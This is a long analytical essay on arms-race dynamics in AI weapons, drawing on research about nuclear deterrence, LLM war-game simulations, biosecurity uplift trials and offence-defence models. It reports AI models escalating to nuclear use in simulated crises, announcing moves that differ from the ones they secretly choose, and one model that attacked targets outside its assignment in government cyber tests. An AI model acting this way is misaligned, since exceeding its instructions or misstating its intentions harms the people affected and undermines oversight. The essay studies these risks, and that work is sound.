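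The Pentagon objected to any limit that a contractor might set, so the dispute does not establish that it planned to let Claude fire weapons. Its objection to such limits is defensible, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But the dispute suggests how competition between suppliers could weaken restraint. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that the designation could discourage AI developers from setting safeguards at all. If one company loses its military business by refusing a use that another accepts, the military still gets nearly the same weapons.

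### Using weapons before anyone has tested them

Suppose an army needs two years to test a new drone and expects its rival to have a similar one in service within a year. It can deploy the drone early and find the faults in battle. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with weapons that may fail in conditions neither has tested.

Hegseth has openly defended this kind of haste. In an order on military AI quoted by the legal website Lawfare, he stated that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is Schmachtenberger's first premise, and Hegseth has the power to act on it. The order only sets priorities, though, and the rules for carrying them out can require more caution.

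One such set of rules covers defences against drones. A Pentagon release, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, directs officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, and officials may grant interim approval when tests support a low or manageable risk. The services are not to repeat a safety review for the same system in the same use unless something material has changed. These rules cut paperwork but keep the tests, and delay can also harm people when hostile drones are overhead. But the rules put the burden of proof on whoever wants to wait, because officials must explain in writing why they refused a request.

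Even long testing does not find every fault in a weapon. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries, in service for almost twenty years, shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The losses, though terrible for the crews, did not change the outcome of the war.

A flaw becomes much more dangerous when many weapons share it. If each of 10,000 drones has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking the wrong side, and the faults are independent, about ten will do so. If the faults all come from one error in shared software, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none will and a 0.1 per cent chance that all 10,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, but only the shared error could realistically turn every drone against the wrong side. A small trial would probably miss the shared error, particularly if it appears only in unusual conditions.

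Ten thousand drones attacking the wrong side would be a military disaster, but it would not end a civilization. A faulty system could do that only if it started a larger war, or if its operators could not switch it off and it controlled either far more destructive weapons or something a whole society depends on, such as its electricity supply. Conventional drones meet none of these conditions by themselves, so the case for alarm about poor testing is strongest for cyber weapons and for anything connected to nuclear forces.

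### Decisions too fast for people

An operator who needs 20 seconds to check a target can approve three in a minute. If 30 drones arrive in that minute, the operator must either let the defences fire by themselves or lose most of what they protect. This gives attackers a reason to send drones in large numbers, and automatic defences give them a reason to automate their attacks as well. Each side removes human checks because the other's speed leaves too little time for them, even if neither side wants machines in charge.

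Two automated systems can then react to each other in ways that neither side planned. Something similar happened on American stock markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive one leading index down by about 9 per cent that afternoon, mostly within minutes. A five-second halt in one futures market helped to stop the fall, and prices soon recovered. An exchange can impose a halt because every trader has to go through it. Two armies have no such intermediary, which is the difficulty Schmachtenberger describes in his second premise.

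A government might also remove people from weapons decisions to win a confrontation, even if it has plenty of time to think. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) which suggest that a nuclear threat can be more believable with an automated system behind it, because people have less control. If both sides automate for this reason, there is no one on either side who can back down.

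In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to assess the warning. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, so he reported a false alarm. Although this one incident is limited evidence, since other officers would also have had to be mistaken before anyone launched, Petrov did need those minutes to make his judgment.

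Most fast battles would end without a catastrophe because drones run out of fuel and guns run out of ammunition, forcing pauses in which commanders can reconsider. The danger is greatest where those limits are weak, as in cyberwar, or where a fast conventional battle threatens nuclear forces. For a catastrophe to happen, automated responses would have to intensify each other and reach weapons of mass destruction or the supplies that keep people alive, with nobody able to stop them in time.

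### Fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence works if a country can absorb an attack and still strike back. Missiles on trucks and submarines survive because an enemy cannot find them all. AI might make it possible to find them all by searching satellite images, radio signals and sonar for traces that human analysts would miss.

A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker can destroy each with 95 per cent probability, independently of the rest. On average five survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is about 0.6 per cent. At 99 per cent for each launcher, the chance rises to about 37 per cent, which is still a reckless gamble. This reassuring result depends on the assumption of independence, which may not hold. If a single method can locate every submarine, they either all stay hidden or all become visible, and having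 many of them no longer protects them.

The defender can become dangerous without believing that a strike would succeed completely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that firing first does the defender 80 units of harm, whatever the rival intended. Being hit first does it 85 units of harm if most of its weapons would survive and 100 if they would not, while waiting does it no harm if no attack comes. To minimise its expected harm, the defender should fire first only if it thinks the chance of an imminent attack is above 80/85, or about 94 per cent, when its weapons are safe, and above 80 per cent when they are vulnerable. Both thresholds are high because a nuclear war is ruinous for whoever starts it.

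Each side's fear increases the other's. The rival can see that the threshold for attacking first has fallen, so it has more reason to expect an attack and to fire first itself. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It is an especially dangerous form of the security dilemma, and it can happen even if the new technology doesn't work, as long as a government believes that it might.

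Governments have safer options than firing early. They can build more launchers, use decoys and move their weapons more often, and AI can help hide weapons as well as find them. They can also automate retaliation. Former Soviet officers have described a system called Perimeter that would let a small crew in a bunker launch the surviving missiles after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Such a system reduces the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning, but it is another machine that could fail.

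This is the most direct of the four paths to catastrophe, since the nuclear weapons that would do the damage already exist. AI would only have to make governments less confident that their own weapons would survive an attack. Catastrophe would then require a crisis while that confidence was low, a government that chose to fire rather than wait, and a large exchange. People disagree about how many would survive a full-scale nuclear war, but few would deny that it might do lasting damage to civilization.

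### Weapons that spread

States pay for the research and the early mistakes in developing an AI weapon. After that, others can buy, capture, copy or steal it for a small part of the original cost. Software spreads faster than missiles because it only has to be copied, while missiles have to be built in factories.

Cyber weapons have already escaped the control of states or spread beyond their intended targets. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack disrupted hospitals in Britain and computers in about 150 countries. The United States blamed North Korea. The attackers used a method for breaking into computers that, according to Microsoft, had been stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later, malicious software aimed at Ukraine spread to companies around the world. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military, and the White House put the damage at about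 $10 billion. People repaired the damage from both attacks.

The spread of AI weapons leads to catastrophe only if the weapons can do enormous harm without a large organisation behind them, defences cost far more than attacks, and no state can find and stop the users. Small armed drones probably do not meet these conditions. Each one carries little explosive, and somebody has to buy, store and launch them, so a group would need something like an army to kill a million people with them. AI that helps people attack computer networks or develop weapons of mass destruction comes closer.

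The spread of AI weapons also makes the trap harder to escape. Two governments that regret a race can agree to end it, but they cannot take back weapons that others have copied, so their agreement achieves less as more parties get them.

### War games between language models

Nobody has fought a war with advanced AI on both sides, so some researchers have used language models to simulate one. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, February 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 short scenarios drawn from a catalogue of AI risks. Another model wrote each scenario to fit one of six games, including the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. Each model usually played against a copy of itself, and the researchers counted how often it chose the move that was best for the two sides combined.

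In one scenario, the model is the defence minister of a mid-sized state whose laboratories already fly drones that can kill without human confirmation. It must accept strict, verifiable limits or push ahead with deployment, while a rival makes the same choice. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 accepted the limits and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast pushed ahead. The choices were typical of both models:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
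|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 per cent | 70 per cent | 92 per cent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Average of 15 models | 47 per cent | 57 per cent | 77 per cent |

The average across all six games was 61 per cent. Wording greatly affected the results. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the selfish move about 91 per cent of the time. A trusted mediator who privately advised both sides raised the share of good choices by 31 percentage points in a group of six models. But in chicken, letting the players exchange messages raised the rate of mutual disaster from 6 to 26 per cent, and contracts raised it to 38 per cent. Models that predicted the other side would swerve often drove straight.

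Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a longer contest in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. A nuclear move also had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of going further than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

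At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to step back only 25 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Three moves reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose one of them, in a crisis built around fear of a first strike. In his main text, Payne attributes the other two to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2's smaller attacks to the top of the scale, though in some footnotes he describes them as the model's own choice.

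The rules partly explain this. In each turn, territory moves towards whichever side has escalated further, and a side that gains enough of it wins, so a side that makes concessions almost automatically loses ground. The scenarios also contained prompts such as a warning that the opportunity might not come again. Yet the rules did not make escalation inevitable. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne warns that 21 games are too few to be confident of every result.

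Older studies had similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate, and that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Both studies tested models that are now long out of date.

All this is weak evidence about how states behave. A model faces no personal loss in a simulated war. A government has rival ministries, lawyers and generals who may refuse an order, and it acts on payoffs that nobody has written down for it. The weapons scenario in *GT-HARMBENCH* gives the player a ranking of the four outcomes, so it cannot help settle whether real governments face a prisoner's dilemma. One model cooperates 98 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent, so the choice evidently depends on how a company trained its model as well as on the situation.

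The games are better evidence about AI that advises commanders. A general who asks a model for options may get advice shaped by the same tendencies, though the general would still have to choose to follow it. GPT-5.2's change under a deadline suggests that a model could pass a safety test without time pressure and then recommend drastic action in a real emergency.

### Is it an arms race at all?

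Scharre argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that militaries were competing in AI but were not in an arms race, and he told Rodriguez that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget. He prefers to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the armed forces that learn to use the technology well. If he is right, a state gains little by rushing, because a weapon that its own soldiers do not trust gives it little advantage.

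The budget figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A multipolar trap does not depend on how much the rivals spend, and an army can cut testing time or give up human control while spending almost nothing. Civilian companies also pay for most of the research. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, objects that the leading AI companies are driven by profit and are not building weapons. This describes their motives fairly, but armed forces can use a general model even if the company that made it does not build weapons. The Pentagon kept using Anthropic's model Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran after its dispute with the company began, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

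Scharre also thinks the competition is dangerous. He warned in 2021 that people who believe they are in an arms race may cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems, and he feared faster wars and a loss of human control. He has since told TIME that accidents with weaponised AI "will happen", and admitted that this worry puts him in a minority among national security experts. He therefore disagrees with Schmachtenberger mostly about how strong the pressure is and whether talk of a race adds to it.

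An arms race may not lead to war. Political scientists have argued about this since Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, and in only 3 of the other 71. Critics pointed out that he had split the world wars into many separate disputes between pairs of countries, so a few events dominated the count. Paul Diehl (1983) combined these disputes and measured arms build-ups differently. In his data, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and most of the wars followed no such build-up. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made war between major powers more likely before 1945 but had no clear effect afterwards, perhaps because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful.

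Even Wallace's figures would not prove that arms races cause wars, since countries that expect to fight have reason to arm. The research makes it hard to claim that a race for AI weapons must end in war, but it gives less reason to rule out catastrophe. If fear of nuclear retaliation has kept the peace since 1945, technology that weakens a country's ability to retaliate, or shortens the time its leaders have to think, threatens what made later arms races safer.

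### Do precise weapons reduce harm?

The strongest humanitarian argument for AI weapons is that they could kill fewer bystanders. The United States made this argument in a 2018 paper to the United Nations expert group. A weapon that recognises its target can use a smaller explosive, call off an attack when civilians appear, and keep soldiers from firing in panic. Someone who accepts this might think an army that refuses AI is more reckless than one that uses it.

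A weapon that kills fewer civilians in each strike can still increase total deaths if armies strike more often. If it halves the civilian deaths per strike but is so cheap and free of risk that commanders order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. The benefit also depends on the attacker wanting to spare civilians, since a weapon that can recognise soldiers can be set to target a particular group of people instead.

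Greater accuracy can also raise the risk of catastrophe. A country that wanted to destroy a rival's missiles without a nuclear attack would need weapons that could find small, moving targets and hit them reliably. Improvements that spare civilians living next to an arms depot can therefore lead a nuclear power to believe that its deterrent is no longer safe.

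## Technology that multiplies the harm one person can do

The weapons described so far belong mostly to states. Schmachtenberger's third premise is that technology gives more people more power, and his fourth is that the harm from a race grows with that power until nobody can undo it. Judging these premises requires knowing how fast AI is improving and whether the improvement helps attackers more than defenders.

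### Is AI an exponential technology?

A quantity grows exponentially if it increases by the same factor over equal periods of time. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after one year and 512 times as large after three.

The best-known trend of this kind in AI comes from METR, a research institute that gives models tasks, mostly in programming, and compares them with skilled people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, but the rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives these doubling times:

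| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, reports about four months for recent models, which is close to the middle figure.

These differences grow quickly. If the best model now has a horizon of 16 hours, the best model a year later would have a horizon of about 58 hours on the slowest trend and about 275 hours on the fastest. METR cannot easily check which trend is right, because it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the best models had reached that level by May 2026.

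Even a steady trend would not quite fit the definition of exponential technology, which concerns power for a given cost. AI companies have spent far more on each generation of models, so part of the gain came from higher spending. Spending cannot grow like this for long, because a yearly budget that starts at $1 billion and doubles every year passes $1 trillion in ten years.

A trend can also end because the measure has a maximum. The same survey reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Later models can barely improve on that score, even if they are much better at mathematics. Scores can therefore level off while AI keeps improving, and a rising trend gives little warning of when it will stop.

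Harm need not grow as fast as capability. Suppose a project takes ten weeks of work at a computer and ten weeks in a laboratory. If AI makes the computer work eight times as fast, the project takes a little over 11 weeks instead of 20. Even if AI made the computer work instantaneous, the project would still take ten weeks. For someone planning an attack, the slow part may be obtaining materials or avoiding arrest. Good work at a computer can also fail to produce a useful result. In one study the survey describes, an AI agent spent six days on open research problems and completed much of the engineering, but experts rejected both of its papers.

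### What power per person consists of

Power per person is the greatest harm that one person or small group can cause with available tools. People who say it is growing may mean that the worst possible harm has increased, that more people can cause a given amount of harm, or that causing it takes less skill and money.

The worst harm possible and the number of people able to cause it can change separately. Hydrogen bombs greatly increased the worst possible harm in the 1950s, but only a few leaders could order their use. A clear textbook can reduce the skill a novice needs without adding to what an expert could already do.

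AI may change several of them at once. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that AI agents can now do some biological design work on their own, so more people can use specialised tools. Agents can also "raise the ceiling" on what experts can do by letting them test far more designs than before.

Phil Torres, who studies global catastrophes, writes in Nautilus that the ratio of killers to killed is falling. He calls this trend "omniviolence", a term from the political scientist Daniel Deudney. He cites a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which three people program and launch enough small drones to kill a million people. The scenario doesn't address how they would buy and store so many drones.

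The ratio also leaves out how many people could carry out such an attack. An American president who ordered a full nuclear attack in 1965 might have killed a hundred million people, so the lowest possible ratio has been tiny for decades. It would be new for many people to come close to having that kind of power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back, because people cannot uninvent a technology. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

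Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have banned physics research, but some scientists would have guessed the reason, and others abroad would have made the discovery independently. Nobody could have confiscated all the glass and metal. Most people would never have built a bomb, but a few would have, and they would have destroyed many cities.

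Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch their populations closely enough to stop almost every individual or small group from acting illegally.
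- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Schmachtenberger had made versions of the points about policing and states. His argument did not include the apocalyptic residual, because in it ordinary self-interest is enough to cause the disaster.

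Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for more than a decade. This includes events from which a civilization could recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a larger share of its people. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

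He sorts the possible dangers into four types:

| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | "Easy nukes", the bomb made of glass and metal |
| 2a | A few powerful parties have a reason to use great destructive power | "Safe first strike" |
| 2b | Very many parties have a reason to do a little damage each | A much worse form of global warming |
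| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

To illustrate the "safe first strike", Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which both sides could easily track missile submarines and neither could detect a launch. The fear of a disarming strike would have been much stronger, and could have started a war that neither government wanted. He points out that a handful of leaders with nuclear weapons would be no great worry if only one in a million would ever fire first. The danger comes from a situation that gives normal leaders a reason to fire first.

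The argument about AI weapons draws on both thought experiments. When states build AI weapons because their rivals might, the danger resembles the safe first strike, and judging it requires evidence about the incentives of a few governments. If the weapons spread, or the AI models behind them help small groups to attack, the danger is closer to easy nukes, and the relevant evidence is about how many people can misuse the technology. A race connects the two dangers because states pay to develop technology that others later copy.

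A race can also lead people to risk a catastrophic accident they would otherwise avoid. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not. But such calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a test explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. Bostrom imagines a case in which the wartime calculations left a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study could have settled the question. The project's leaders might still have gone ahead, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. He classes this case with the safe first strike because better coordination could have prevented it. By the same test, a developer is in a trap if, because a rival is close behind, it knowingly releases an AI it may not be able to control.

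A technology can be a black ball even if only a few people can use it. Most cities would probably survive if five people with moderate skills needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, they would only have to succeed once to cause a catastrophe.

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look like chance. Inventors usually build on existing technologies in steps that others can follow, so researchers could map the likely paths and identify the dangerous ones in advance. He is right that few inventions arrive without warning. People discussed AI weapons, for example, long before anyone had them. But mapping the dangers does little to stop a party that sees them and builds the technology anyway because it expects its rival to.

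### One chance in a million

Suppose that *E* people each have the power to cause a disaster, and that each has a probability *P* of using it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*. With *P* at one in a million, the results are:

| People with the power | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
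| 10,000 | 1 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 100,000 | 9.5 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 1 million | 63 per cent | over 99.9 per cent |

Nobody in the bottom row is more violent than anybody in the top row. The danger grows only because more people have the power.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, uses the same calculation to estimate how long civilizations last. He counts a civilization as ended when it can no longer communicate with other stars, and he assumes that the first use of the power ends it. The chance of surviving *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. For nuclear weapons he sets *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For the median to reach 1,000 years, each leader's yearly probability of using the weapons must be no more than about one in 2,900.

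Biotechnology could raise *E* much further. Sotos counted about 180,000 scientists who had each authored at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If one future discovery gave all of them the power to end civilization, civilization would have a median lifespan of 1,000 years only if each scientist's chance of using that power were about one in 260 million per year.

The 180,000 figure is not an estimate of today's danger, because the discovery is hypothetical, many of these scientists could not make and deliver a weapon, and Sotos says far fewer people actually engineer organisms. *P* is also a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it. With 180,000 people, the median is about 4 years if *P* is one in a million and almost 4,000 years if it is one in a billion.

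In Sotos's model, a civilization's median lifespan falls from 600 years to about 190 if *E*, the number of people who have the power, grows by 1 per cent a year instead of staying constant. If *E* doubled every year, his formula would give about 9 years. Exponential growth is thus most dangerous when it applies to *E*, though *E* cannot exceed the world's population.

The model assumes that people act independently, but they imitate each other and react to the same events. Suppose that half of all years are calm, with no risk from anyone, and half are violent, with a risk of two in a million from each person. Each person's average risk is still one in a million, but with a million people the average yearly risk of civilization ending falls from 63 to 43 per cent, because attempts bunch together in the violent years and one is enough to end civilization. With less destructive weapons, bunching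 would do more harm, since police and hospitals would face several attacks at once.

Independence also fails when an attack needs a team. Someone who needs four helpers must find four people who are willing and will not go to the police. That probably prevents many attacks today, but AI could weaken this protection by doing the helpers' work.

A constant *P* assumes that each person with the power is equally likely to cause a disaster every year, however long they have had it. Suppose instead that one person in a million is dangerous and would act within a year of gaining the power, while nobody else ever would. If 100,000 people gain the power, the chance of disaster in the first year is still 9.5 per cent. If nobody else gains it, the chance of disaster within ten years is also 9.5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under a constant *P*. The danger in any year then depends on how many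 people are new to the power.

Ćirković argues that the membership of the apocalyptic residual also changes, and that totalitarian rule creates many of its members. His main illustration is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is not evidence of how often this happens, but it is reasonable to expect *P* to change with political conditions.

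Finally, Sotos assumes that every attempt succeeds. If only one in 100 did, the yearly risk from a million people would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. As Bostrom notes, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist organisation al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, so the motive exists. Neither acquired a weapon that could kill millions. Since both had money and committed members, they probably lacked the skill and materials, and AI might supply some of the skill.

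### How much does AI help an attacker?

AI models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it by hand.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran that trial in the summer of 2025 and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned about half to use only the internet and the rest to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the methods.

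Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a novice may not recognise these errors.

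This result surprised people who study the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. Hong and colleagues report the forecasts as 27 per cent succeeding with AI and 12 per cent without it.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped, because so few people finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, since the models date from mid-2025 and novices will get better at using them.

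AI helps much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI raised their accuracy on biology problems from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper calls this a 4.16-fold gain, but that figure compares odds; accuracy rose about three and a half times.

AI models seem to have become more helpful with such work as they have grown more capable. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 study in which AI gave 15 teams no significant advantage over using the internet. It also lists a later trial in which the gain was 2.5-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.7-fold with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. The studies used different tasks, so they give only a rough idea of the trend.

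Novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They are far fewer than novices, but each starts much closer to being able to do serious harm.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a newer trial, which adds little because it was small and the novices in it wrote plans but did no laboratory work. The company wanted to know whether its model, Beam, gave more help than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. It concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but the trial was too small to support so strong a conclusion. Testing only whether each new model is more dangerous than the last one released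 can also make every release look harmless while the total danger keeps rising.

Cyberattacks require no laboratory work, so skill on a computer should translate into harm more directly. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of the runs, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment without being asked, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3 per cent.

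That is good evidence that AI can carry out such attacks in a simulation with little human help. It shows less clearly how fast the ability is growing, because the newer model may have been more inclined to exceed its instructions. The test also doesn't measure how much the version on sale, which has safeguards, would help a criminal. For the third premise, though, cyberattacks are more worrying than biology, because copies of a capable model could give many people skills that few have now.

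### When defenders have the same tools

Defenders use AI too. The offence-defence balance is the cost of a successful attack compared with the cost of preventing it. Scholars often express it as a fixed ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the ratio can change as both sides invest more, even if they keep investing equally.

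One of their models concerns flaws in software. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* at random and the defender finds and repairs *D*. The attacker can expect to be left with *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that still work. If the program has 100 flaws and the two sides search equally hard, the results are:

| Flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
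| 30 | 21 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 70 | 21 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

At first, extra searching helps the attacker, because the two sides seldom find the same flaws. Later it helps the defender, who by then has repaired almost all the flaws. The same AI tool can therefore help either side, depending on how many flaws each was already finding. If each side used to find 10 flaws and the tool makes both five times as productive, the attacker goes from 9 usable flaws to 25. If each side used to find 18, the same increase takes the attacker from about 15 usable flaws to 9.

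Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. Until the defender has enough troops to hold the whole front, an attacker can concentrate its troops against a thinly held part. They expect the pattern wherever a defender can hold any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet those conditions. If each missile faces one interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, 2 missiles out of 10 get through, and 200 out of 1,000. Firing more interceptors may not stop the rest, because they get in each other's way. Drone swarms may or may not meet the conditions. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, which might let them close off the air around the place they are defending.

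Defenders gain the same AI tools as attackers, as the software model assumes and as people often point out in response to fears about AI. But equal tools don't guarantee an equal contest, because the result depends on how close the defender is to covering everything. Defenders also have an advantage if AI tools tend to find the same flaws for whoever uses them, since a company that runs the tool first leaves little for an attacker to find.

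The model is also too favourable to defenders because it assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders repair each flaw as soon as they find it. Companies that use AI to write more software may add flaws faster than they remove them, and a hospital with old equipment may take months to install a repair. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders in the long run only if it finds flaws faster than new ones appear. In the short run, they think it could favour either side.

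A shift towards attack does not always leave states worse off. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper. That result is not very reassuring if the attacker's weapon can kill most of a population, because even a quick war could then be large.

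Biological weapons are the hardest to defend against. Sotos points out that defenders would have to detect a disease, develop a remedy, make perhaps billions of doses and get them to people before the disease takes hold. They may also need a different remedy for each of the many diseases an attacker could choose. Sotos accepts that a working defence would sharply reduce *E*, and some protections, such as filtered air, work against unidentified diseases. But a vaccine takes months to make and distribute, whereas software companies can send a fix around the world in hours. If AI ever helps with laboratory work the way it has begun to help with computer work, attackers could benefit well before defenders do.

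## Why more power per person changes the trap

People usually survived the traps of the past. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger said that hunters who had killed off the game in one region moved to another. He thinks a worldwide economy with far more powerful tools could leave people nowhere to move to. More power per person would then make the worst outcome of a trap much worse, though it doesn't always make people more likely to fall into the trap.

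### Recoverable and unrecoverable traps

A trap is recoverable if enough people, knowledge and resources survive the worst outcome to repair the damage. In June 1969, oil and rubbish on the Cuyahoga River in Ohio caught fire. Public anger about such pollution helped persuade Congress to pass the Clean Water Act in 1972, and fish later returned to the river. The country could correct its mistake because the damage was local and easy to see.

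Even a local recovery can take decades. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992, after the stock had collapsed, and did not lift the ban until 2024. Better equipment had helped the fleets keep finding cod while the numbers fell, so the decline was hard to see from their catches. More generally, a system can pass the point of no return before anyone sees the full consequences, according to Schmachtenberger's outline on Civilization Emerging.

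Powerful technology can also let one person harm everyone at once. Schmachtenberger compares a destructive person to a cancer cell. A cancer cell normally affects only the cells around it, so the body has a chance to repair or kill it. A person with powerful technology is more like a cancer cell that could send its defect to every other cell in the body.

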